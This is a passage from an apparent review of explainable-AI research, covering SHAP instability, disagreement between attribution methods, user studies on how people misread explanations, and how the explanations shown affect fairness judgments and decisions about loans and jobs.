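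Their main example is an applicant from the German Credit data, whom they call Alice. A neural network puts the probability that she is a bad risk at 94%. One run of SHAP gives the amount of credit, her existing credits and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. Another gives her savings, her checking account and her credit history, so the two lists have nothing in common. Over five runs, the features scored as follows:

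| Feature | Median score | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

Alice is an extreme case. For the median applicant in this dataset, the same three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice's explanations varied because SHAP samples both background cases and combinations of features, since 16 features produce too many combinations to try them all. The second seed did not control the sampling of combinations, so the experiment cannot separate the two sources of variation.

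The results for Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset about borrowers who fall behind on payments, are stronger evidence. It has only ten features, so SHAP could try every combination, which leaves the choice of background cases as the main source of variation. For the same type of neural network, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs, and the leading feature differed in 42.9%, compared with 4.4% on German Credit. Explanations could also be unstable when the model's prediction was confident.

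Researchers often measure stability by the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, but this measure would have missed these changes. Hwang and colleagues compared these distances with a benchmark based on randomly allocated scores, and the share of pairs above the benchmark rounded to 0% on every dataset. A small change in scores adds little distance but can reorder features whose scores are close. If two features score 0.05 and 0.04 in one run and 0.04 and 0.05 in the next, the distance is only 0.014, but the reader sees a different main reason.

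A steadier way to choose the background can still give different explanations from those computed with all the training data. K-means, the cluster-centre shortcut mentioned earlier, gave almost the same explanation every time. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features it gave differed from those computed with all the training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn cases. An analyst who looked only at stability would have preferred K-means, although it explained the decision against a different background from the full training data.

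### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Retraining is a separate issue because it changes the model itself. For most tasks, a developer could choose among many models with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event.

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. For the roughly 68% of cases where all five models predicted the same class, the study compared the models' SHAP feature rankings in pairs. In 35.4% of comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 76.8% at least one of the top three features differed. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Among COMPAS defendants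 whom both kinds of model rated high-risk, the main reason was prior convictions for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age for the logistic regression.

These results probably overstate how much the type of model matters:

- Two models can both predict "high risk" while giving quite different probabilities. The logistic regressions were also somewhat less accurate, at 79% on average against about 82% for the trees.
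- Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values with one algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the tool. With LIME, the gap between the two average correlations fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the fall to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different models look more alike.
- In a control experiment, XGBoost models trained with different seeds had identical rankings. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so these were probably identical models.

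Other studies support the general finding, though they don't compare types of model. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, retraining the same kind of model with a new seed could change which feature ranked as most important. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks that predicted the same class for the same input often had markedly different attributions if they had different random starting points.

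Unlike conflicting runs of SHAP on one model, conflicting explanations of two models can both be entirely faithful, because the models compute different things. How much the difference matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An applicant who contests a refusal needs an explanation of the model the lender used, and other models are irrelevant. A researcher who wants to learn what causes default should worry if an equally accurate model yields a different explanation. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models agreed more in their explanations, those explanations tended to be closer to the process that generated the data. Agreement between models is therefore useful evidence about the world, but not about how any one model works.

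### Different answers to different questions

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same conflicts between rankings. They argue that much of this disagreement is only apparent, since the conflicts arise mainly because the methods measure different things and only secondarily because some methods are better than others.

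They illustrate this with a network trained to predict the sum of several terms, one of which is a feature with an average value of 2. When this feature is exactly 2, the plain gradient is about 1, because the output rises by one unit for each unit of the feature. Gradient × Input gives about 2, the feature's whole contribution compared with zero. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives about 0, because the feature equals its average. All three numbers are right, but the same feature could rank first or last depending on which one is used.

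This account fits the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, since both measure sensitivity to small changes, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with integrated gradients, since both divide the output among the features. Methods of different kinds disagreed strongly. Koenen and Wright also found that methods that divide up the output correlate well when their scores for a single feature are compared across many people. In a linear model, a new baseline adds the same constant to everyone's score for that feature, so the correlation does not change. An applicant, however, sees a ranking of features for one person, and those constants can reorder it.

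Several papers try to state the questions more precisely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares what people use each family of methods to find out with what those methods actually estimate, which is often narrower. *GRANITE* (2026) uses "disagreement" only for explanations that have the same kind of target but differ in how they fill in absent features or treat feature interactions. It then searches for regions of the data where such explanations agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the question of which explanation is correct as usually ill-posed, and offers a ten-item checklist of assumptions for researchers to report with their scores.

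If the methods answer different questions, it makes sense to choose the question first and then the method. Few participants in the user study reasoned this way. One who answered "it depends" said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline person or the model's immediate local behaviour. But a difference in questions cannot explain why Alice's reasons changed. Each run with randomly drawn background cases estimated the same quantity, so the differences between those runs are error.

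*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) suggests choosing by faithfulness instead. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the case being explained, and differ only in how they define "near" and how they measure error. It also proves that no method can be best for every definition of "near", so the user has to choose a definition before asking which method is most faithful. The user also has to choose how to measure faithfulness. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), existing criteria differ in which changes to the input they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores. Most take an average, while others calculate a correlation. Two analysts who both look for the most faithful explanation can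 therefore choose different ones.

### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explanation method. Ordinary training minimises the error of the predictions. They add a penalty for disagreement between two methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients:

total loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

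The disagreement term combines the correlation between the two sets of scores with the correlation between their rankings. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on agreement.

With λ at 0.5, agreement improved on cases the model had not seen in training. On a dataset of California house prices, the share of feature pairs that plain gradients and integrated gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was part of the penalty. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset, and the networks remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets.

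Higher agreement could mean that the penalty had made the explanations uninformative. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value and counted how often one of them appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% with the penalty. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%, so the explanations had evidently not become noise. But the test checks only whether a method can recognise useless features, and gives little evidence of whether it ranks the useful ones correctly. As Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge, there are no known correct scores to compare with, and they did not test whether people make better judgments with these models.

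Agreement between two methods is weak evidence of faithfulness because both can miss the same things. For example, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both assign zero importance to black pixels, so they can agree perfectly and both mislead. A lender that adopted this kind of training would also be explaining a different model from the one it would otherwise have used, and the training cannot help with refusals already made with an existing model.

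The penalty made the networks behave more like linear models, but linearity alone does not explain the improvement in agreement. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used weight decay, a standard technique, to make other networks similarly linear without the penalty, agreement hardly improved. The earlier loan model is exactly linear, yet gradients and SHAP can rank its two features in opposite orders.

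### Reporting many runs

Hwang and colleagues recommend that analysts run SHAP several times and report the spread of results, as in the table for Alice. They also suggest a separate list of features that reach the top three in at least four runs out of five, though the cut-off is only an illustration. This list would contain something useful for most German Credit applicants, but it would be empty for Alice. An empty list is less misleading than either of the single runs, but it gives her nothing to act on.

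More computing can reduce the variation. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 background cases to 19% with 1,600. But even with 100 cases, a single run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents methods that need less computing, including tests of whether the top features and their order are correct with high probability, and versions of SHAP and LIME that sample with that goal. These techniques address only random error, so the analyst still has to choose the method and background.

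Thackshanaramana extends the idea from repeated runs to different models. The reliability score is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. When four models scored above 0.7 on a case, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they scored below 0.5. The explanations for one COMPAS defendant scored 0.38, and Thackshanaramana would send such a case to a human reviewer instead of issuing a single explanation.

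A low score shows that the reasons depend on which model the developer happened to choose, but not that the chosen model's explanation is wrong. This dependence is worth knowing about before deployment. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should show how such models differ, because the differences can help a developer choose among them. A summary of only what the models have in common would omit that information.

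*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combining several models can make explanations more consistent, but does not claim that this solves the problem. Combining models is easiest to justify when the lender also uses the combined model to make its decisions, because the explanation then describes the model that refused the applicant.

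## What readers conclude beyond what the display shows

Readers can form false beliefs about a model even when its explanation is stable and accurate. To trace how this happens, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator*, all of whom had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees studied explanations of a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit limit. One applicant, called Alex in the study, had received a score of 31.

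Each interviewee saw three displays about Alex, one at a time. The first gave SHAP scores for the model's six features. The second was a counterfactual explanation, with the smallest changes that would improve the outcome. The third was a set of response curves, which plot how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the other five stayed the same. After each display, the researchers asked four questions:

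- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a particular feature count for or against Alex?
- Would raising that feature raise or lower the score?
- What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

Readers can answer the first two of the four questions from the SHAP scores, the last two from the curves, and only the last from the counterfactual. The interviewees generally read the displays correctly when the answer was there, but when it was missing, they rarely said so and instead inferred one from their own assumptions about the display.

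| Display | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | A feature's score shows what would happen if the feature increased | 4 of 9 |
| SHAP scores | The signs of the scores show how to change the features to do better | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The features in the smallest change mattered most to the original score | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of a change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 of 9 |
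| Response curves | The steepest curve belongs to the most important feature | 9 of 9 |
| Response curves | The height of the curve at the current value is the feature's contribution | 6 of 9 |
| Response curves | Other applicants have the same curves | 9 of 9 |

### From a correct display to a false belief

One interviewee reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". This reasoning works when higher values raise the score, as they do for income and savings in the two-feature loan model described earlier. Suppose the lender also subtracts one point for each unit of debt, and the applicant owes 5 units when the average is 2. SHAP then assigns debt −3. An applicant who followed the interviewee's rule would borrow more, which would lower their score further.

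Most people can avoid that mistake by using common sense. Common sense is less helpful with a feature such as the number of open accounts, which could count in an applicant's favour up to a point and against them after that. Reading the scores more carefully would not help either, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, no rule for reading SHAP scores can reliably determine whether raising a feature would raise the output.

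The interviewees assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants because they thought the model applied the same pattern to everyone. A weighted sum works that way, since an extra unit of income adds the same amount to every score. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on others, so extra income might help an applicant with few debts and make little difference to one with many.

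Whether the conclusion about steep curves is an error depends on what "impact" means. Interviewees who chose the steepest curve gave roughly the answer one would get from plain gradients. Xuan and colleagues count it as unsupported because they asked what had produced the score of 31, which SHAP measures and a slope does not. The interviewees had little way of knowing that there were two kinds of importance.

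Xuan and colleagues call such displays "leaky explanations", after the "leaky abstractions" of software engineering. A SHAP chart can be sufficient for a reader who wants to know what counted against Alex. The same chart can be leaky for a reader who wants to know what Alex should do next, because that reader needs to know how the tool calculates its scores.

### Everyday ideas about behaviour

Psychological research on how people explain one another's actions suggests why readers fill such gaps. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that people understand an AI system as an actor with its own picture of the world. In their example, a self-driving car crashed into a wall. Debris on its camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump and left the road.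 People will tend to think the car "believed" the limit was 50 and "wanted" to drive at that speed. They will also distinguish the debris, which caused the mistaken belief, from the bump, which helped cause the crash without affecting what the car believed.

On this theory, an explanation is incomplete if it omits any of these elements or the alternative outcome used for comparison. Readers then fill in the missing part from their own experience and assume the behaviour will generalise to new cases. Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation by whether the reader's idea of the system remains consistent with more of its outputs, and they expect readers to revise that idea when an output contradicts it. Someone who sees only the explanation of their own refusal has no further outputs to check their idea against.

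The interviews fit part of this theory. All nine interviewees expected the model to treat other applicants as it had treated Alex, much as they might expect a loan officer to follow one policy. But in the reasoning Xuan and colleagues report, the interviewees talked about bars and slopes, not about what the model believed or wanted. The study is therefore better evidence that readers fill gaps with their own assumptions than that they imagine a mind behind the output.

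### Experts and the feeling of understanding

Technical training does not prevent these problems. In an early test reported in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 and one of two explanation tools. Six used a tool for generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. The other five used SHAP. All received a tutorial. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked questions that should have led participants to them.

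To create one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Four of the 11 participants found the problem. Three noticed that two features contained the same information about education. This duplication can split the importance between the features and make each look minor. Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate categories for the same type of job.

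Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists, and across the two studies they found that some people trusted the tools because the charts existed and the software was publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often. The study cannot show how much worse participants would have done without the tools, because every participant had one.

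Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how well people think they understand a model in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Psychologists had already shown that people overestimate how well they understand things like bicycles and crossbows, and lower their estimates after trying to explain them. Chromik and colleagues looked for this effect, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in people without technical training who acted as private lenders. The participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with predicted default risks, in which each cell's shading showed its Shapley value.

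Chromik and colleagues observed 40 people in moderated sessions and then ran the study online with 107 more. Participants became less confident in their understanding after the researchers tested it. The researchers suggest that the shading makes a complicated model look like a list of separate effects. Readers who have learned what each feature did in a few cases may feel that they know how the model works, even though the features can affect one another in cases they have not seen. The drop in confidence does not measure how much participants had misunderstood, but it is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people whether an explanation was clear, including many that Suh and colleagues reviewed.

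### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

In the second part of their interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed all three displays together to supply information that individual displays lacked. The answers to all four questions were now on the screen, but the interviewees did not reliably correct their earlier conclusions. They tended to rely on the display they found most intuitive and to treat the others as confirmation or ignore them.

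One person ranked the features by their response curves, saw that the SHAP scores gave a similar ranking, and took this as confirmation that the curves show importance. But two displays can agree on one case while measuring different things, as gradients and SHAP do in the earlier loan example when the background data are approved applicants.

Another interviewee concluded that the number of loans had helped Alex, because Alex was at the peak of that curve. The interviewee also took the counterfactual as support, because it left the number of loans unchanged. A third could not make sense of the SHAP scores and used only the curves, even for questions that the curves could not answer.

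In the last part of the interviews, participants could ask a chatbot questions. It used a language model to interpret each question and choose a suitable explanation method, which ordinary code then ran on the credit model. This made the right information easier to find, but misunderstandings often persisted. One participant read about SHAP scores and still thought the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Another was confused when a ranking for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex, because the chatbot had not explained why they could differ.

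Xuan and colleagues conclude that supplying the right answer and correcting a misreading are separate tasks. Their evidence comes from only nine people, who had given and defended their answers aloud before they saw the other displays. That may have made them more reluctant to change their minds than readers who see everything at once.

### Interfaces that state their limits

Research on teaching has found that people often keep a misconception after reading the correct facts, and are more likely to give it up if a text states that the belief is wrong, explains why and provides an alternative. Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot, Explanation Navigator, on this principle. It has a written record of the purpose, method and limits of each explanation type, including the misreadings from the interviews. When a user asks something that the current display cannot answer, the chatbot says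 so, explains why and shows an explanation that can. For example, a user who asks which feature matters most while looking at response curves would learn that a curve shows the effect of changing a feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score, and would then see SHAP scores.

The researchers tested the system online with 316 people. About half saw SHAP scores and the rest saw response curves. In each half, one group got only the display and a short note on what it shows. A second group used a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but did not give another explanation, and a third used the full version. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered ten questions about two new ones without the chatbot. The display contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

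| Correct answers | Display only | Limits stated | Limits stated and another explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full version raised the share of unanswerable questions that participants recognised as unanswerable by 37 percentage points for SHAP and 44 for response curves. Participants also did better on the answerable questions, with accuracy rising by 13.4 points for response curves, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

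Both chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group with only the display, and had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant. The extra time and attention may explain some of their advantage over the display-only group, but is unlikely to explain the gap between the two chatbot groups, which spent almost the same time. Including another explanation with the statement of limits added a further 16 points for SHAP and 26 for response curves.

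No group in the experiment received another explanation without a statement of limits, so the experiment cannot show whether the statement is necessary. The case for including it still depends on the interviews. The researchers also used those interviews to compile the chatbot's list of misreadings, and the test questions covered much the same topics, so the system may be less effective against mistakes its designers have not anticipated. Even with its help, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

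Participants' ratings would not have revealed these differences. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand, although one group recognised more than twice as many unanswerable questions as another. With SHAP, people who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people who saw only the display. An organisation that chooses its interface by satisfaction ratings would therefore have a reason to leave out information about the limits.

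The problem seems common. From the chat logs, the researchers estimate that 77.5% of participants' questions couldn't be answered from the display they were viewing. The figure is approximate because a language model classified the questions, and requiring participants to ask several questions may have raised it.

### Signed and unsigned scores

In forward simulation, another test of understanding, people predict what the model will output. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used it in *CoAX* to study how small differences in a display change how people reason. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how a model would classify wines from five properties, such as acidity and alcohol content. Some displays had signed scores, with bars pointing towards one class or the other. Others had unsigned scores, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's output without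 revealing that output. These displays left out features that counted against the output.

With signed scores, all the students used the same strategy. They added up the bars, at least roughly, and chose the class with the larger total. With unsigned scores, they had to make up for the missing direction, and they did so in three ways:

- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values for those features.
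- Some used earlier cases to guess which class each feature supported, then added up the bars as if they were signed.
- Some looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's properties. One student decided that a wine was type 1 if vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol.

The last strategy is unsound because a feature's importance depends on its value. A few students found the scores confusing, stopped using them, and relied on the few properties that had seemed to matter in earlier cases.

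Bin Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online with three datasets. In each of two sessions, participants practised on 10 cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the scores visible and 18 with them hidden. A comparison group never saw scores. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Never saw scores | Unsigned, visible | Unsigned, hidden | Signed, visible | Signed, hidden |
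|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 73.7% | 85.8% | 79.7% |
| Forest cover | 58.0% | 61.7% | 58.6% | 94.7% | 56.6% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 69.1% | 83.8% | 66.7% |

Signed scores gave the highest accuracy on every dataset while they were visible, but this is weak evidence that people understood the model. Someone who adds up SHAP bars can usually get the answer without knowing anything about forests. In the forest cover study, which used SHAP, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 56.6% when the bars disappeared, about the same as the 58.0% for people who had never seen an explanation. The other two datasets used LIME, whose scores don't have to add up to the output, which may be one reason accuracy with visible bars was lower there.

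How well people performed when the scores were hidden is a better guide to what they had learned about the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that practice with explanations generally tended to help. But in their pairwise tests against the group that never saw scores, only one of six comparisons showed a significant advantage, for unsigned scores on the wine data.

The researchers fitted a computer model of each strategy to the online participants' answers to infer which strategies they used. With unsigned scores visible, 37–39% of sessions best matched the strategy of guessing directions and adding up the bars, which was also the most accurate. Another 22–35% matched a strategy of ignoring the scores. Nobody asked the online participants how they reasoned, so these are inferences from their answers, but they suggest that many people don't use an explanation they are shown.

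### Rules and weights

The scores in that study explained single outputs. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two ways of explaining a whole model, a small decision tree and a list of weights to multiply by the feature values and add up. Both were surrogate models of a neural network, and the researchers chose cases on which each agreed with the network 90% of the time. The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two, and predicted how the network would classify wines or mushrooms. The researchers hid the explanation on some trials.

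People who learned from the tree were more accurate when they could see it. They scored 78.7% on mushrooms with the tree visible and 63.9% without it, and 74.8% and 63.9% on wines. For people who learned from weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. A tree is easy to follow on the screen, but to use it from memory, a reader has to recall which feature comes next and the exact threshold at each step. A reader who learned from weights may only need to remember that alcohol counts strongly in one direction.

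Neither format was better overall. When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned from weights did better on wines than those who had learned from the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). When it was visible, people using the tree did better on mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%). The researchers attribute this partly to the data, since the mushroom features' effects were less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. A developer therefore cannot choose a format without considering the data and assume readers will understand it.

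Participants also had the harder task of changing one feature so that the network would give a different output. On wines, people shown weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts and people shown the tree in 26.8%, while on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. People shown the tree made smaller changes, probably because they remembered a threshold and moved the value just past it. But the threshold belonged to the tree, and the neural network could switch its output at a different value, so a reader could follow the displayed rule exactly and still be wrong about what the network would do. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated readers on a computer, those who moved the value further past the threshold succeeded more often.

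### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one value for each changed feature, which a reader may mistake for an exact requirement. Some newer methods give a range instead, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranges help people understand a model that predicts house prices. Each of the 236 online participants received one of four treatments: no explanation, SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges. The counterfactuals described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

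Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses with the model's prediction and any explanation in view. Those who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale. The other two explanation groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues interpret this as evidence that ranges are better for understanding, but they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so the results don't show whether ranges are better than single values.

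The first task is also an indirect measure of understanding, since a person could make smaller errors by staying closer to the model's prediction. A second task tested understanding more directly. Participants saw 20 more houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and the price that the model would predict. After each answer, they saw the correct figures and the explanation. No group was significantly better than the others at estimating the model's predictions.

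In the final task, participants chose whether to estimate each house price themselves or delegate it to the model. When they had full information about the house, those who had seen ranges delegated significantly more often than the group without explanations, although they were no better at predicting the model's estimates.

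## How the reasons shown change fairness judgments and decisions

Changing the displayed reasons can affect how fair a model seems and how often people overrule it, even if its recommendations stay the same. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) isolated this effect in an online experiment with 600 people. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation beside it, and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same biographies and recommendations, and only the words highlighted to explain the recommendations differed.

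### Gendered words and job-related words

The researchers trained two logistic regressions with no words in common to get two explanations for one recommendation. One used 543 words typical of professors and teachers, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used 214 words that predict gender, from pronouns and "husband" to less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies for which both models made the same recommendation with similar confidence. A third of the participants saw LIME highlights from the job-word model, a third saw highlights from the gender-word model, and the rest saw none.

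The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 biographies. They labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors, as a model with gender bias tends to do. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57% of the time.

Participants who saw job-related words rated the model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 among those who saw gendered words. They also overruled the model less often. Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points.

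Highlighting job-related or gendered words did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. People who saw gendered words highlighted rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and the ratio between the two did not improve.

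People who gave the model the lowest fairness ratings had overruled 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. This does not prove that a sense of unfairness caused the overrides, because people rated the model after the task, and rejecting many recommendations may have led them to judge it more harshly. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence, and it shows that the choice of highlighted words changed both the ratings and the decisions.

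### Smaller error gaps without better decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues measured the fairness of the decisions by comparing errors for women and men:

error gap = | share of women professors labelled teachers − share of men professors labelled teachers |

Without highlights, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers and 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 percentage points. With gendered highlights the gap fell to 9.7 points, and with job-related highlights it grew. The gap for the opposite error, labelling a teacher as a professor, also shrank with gendered highlights and grew with job-related ones.

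A gap can shrink while accuracy stays the same, as a made-up case shows. Suppose there are 100 women professors, 100 women teachers, 100 men professors and 100 men teachers, and a model labels every woman a teacher and every man a professor. People who always follow the model get 200 of the 400 right. They mislabel all of the women professors and none of the men professors, so the gap is 100 points. If they instead overrule one recommendation in five at random, they still get 200 right, because they add as many mistakes as they correct. But they mislabel 80% of the women professors and 20% of the men professors, so the gap falls to 60 points.

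The participants did something similar, though less randomly. Those who saw gendered words were more likely to reject the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was one. This spread the errors more evenly between women and men, which matters if a wrong label keeps someone from seeing a job advertisement. But it did not reduce the number of errors, and it narrowed the gaps only because the model's mistakes in the study followed the stereotype, since the researchers had deliberately left out mistakes in the other direction.

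The results for job-related words are more worrying. The model whose explanations highlighted these words used no obviously gendered words, yet it made the same stereotyped errors on these biographies as the other model. People rated it as fairer, corrected fewer of its mistakes about men, and ended up with larger gender gaps than people who saw no explanation. Their ratings reflected the highlighted words, which are a poor guide to how a model's errors affect different groups.

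### Bias through gender and through a women's college

Gendered words in an explanation can alert people to possible bias. A model can also discriminate less visibly, through a proxy feature, which is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared discrimination through protected features with discrimination through proxies in a study of 350 people who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time.

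The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each applicant an invented gender, assigned so that men repaid more often. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Both groups saw ten applicants at a time, and the model accepted 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to it.

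When gender was one of the bars, the charts helped people notice the bias, and agreement that the model was fair across genders fell by 0.89 points on a five-point scale. When the bar was a university instead, the charts made no significant difference to the fairness rating. The charts correctly showed the university because the model used it and not gender, just as the model in the earlier example used only one of two matching features.

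People who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who had no explanation. The acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower when gender was visible and 7 points lower when the university was visible, with no significant difference for men. People who could see that the model penalised women therefore followed it more closely.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. Participants' written comments give this some support. Without charts, people judged the universities by their own impressions, and one said they had never heard of Kenyon College. With charts, some followed the model instead and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

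Two features of the scoring complicate the result. The researchers counted a "neutral" answer as agreement with the model, so someone who noticed the bias and felt unsure about a woman the model had rejected was counted as rejecting her too. Estimated accuracy also rose with the charts, by 4 points in the gender version and 2 in the university version. This isn't a point in the charts' favor, because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the data, so people scored better if they discriminated.

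### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applicants, every participant learned that the model had accepted women at about two-thirds the rate of men, and that a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination. Some participants in the university version also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how the results changed for each addition. The ratio is the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, so a rise towards 1 means more equal treatment. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

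| What the researchers added | Fairness rating | Women's acceptance rate | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender version: explanations | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| University version: explanations | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Gender version with explanations: disclosure of the bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| University version with explanations: disclosure of the bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
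| University version with explanations: disclosure of the bias and the link to gender | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

For people who already had explanations of the university model, disclosure made the bias easier to recognise and the decisions more equal. For people without explanations, full disclosure also lowered the fairness rating but did not significantly change the decisions. These people knew the model was biased but could not see which individual predictions the bias had affected.

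Combining explanations with full disclosure mostly repaired harm that the explanations had done. The ratio was only 0.03 higher among people who had both than among people who had neither, and the difference was not significant. A lender that already shows explanations therefore has good reason to disclose a known bias, but one that shows none has little reason to expect fairer decisions from adding both.

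Even the improvement from disclosure is somewhat uncertain. Every participant received some disclosure before the second round, so there was no comparison group to measure how much people would have changed through practice or because the researchers had just asked them about fairness. Some participants found the information hard to use because they could not remember which universities were women's colleges. Others were unmoved, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

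The effect of explanations may also outlast their use. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) on bids for rental housing, in which people who had seen explanations from a biased model kept making less fair decisions after losing access to both the model and its explanations.

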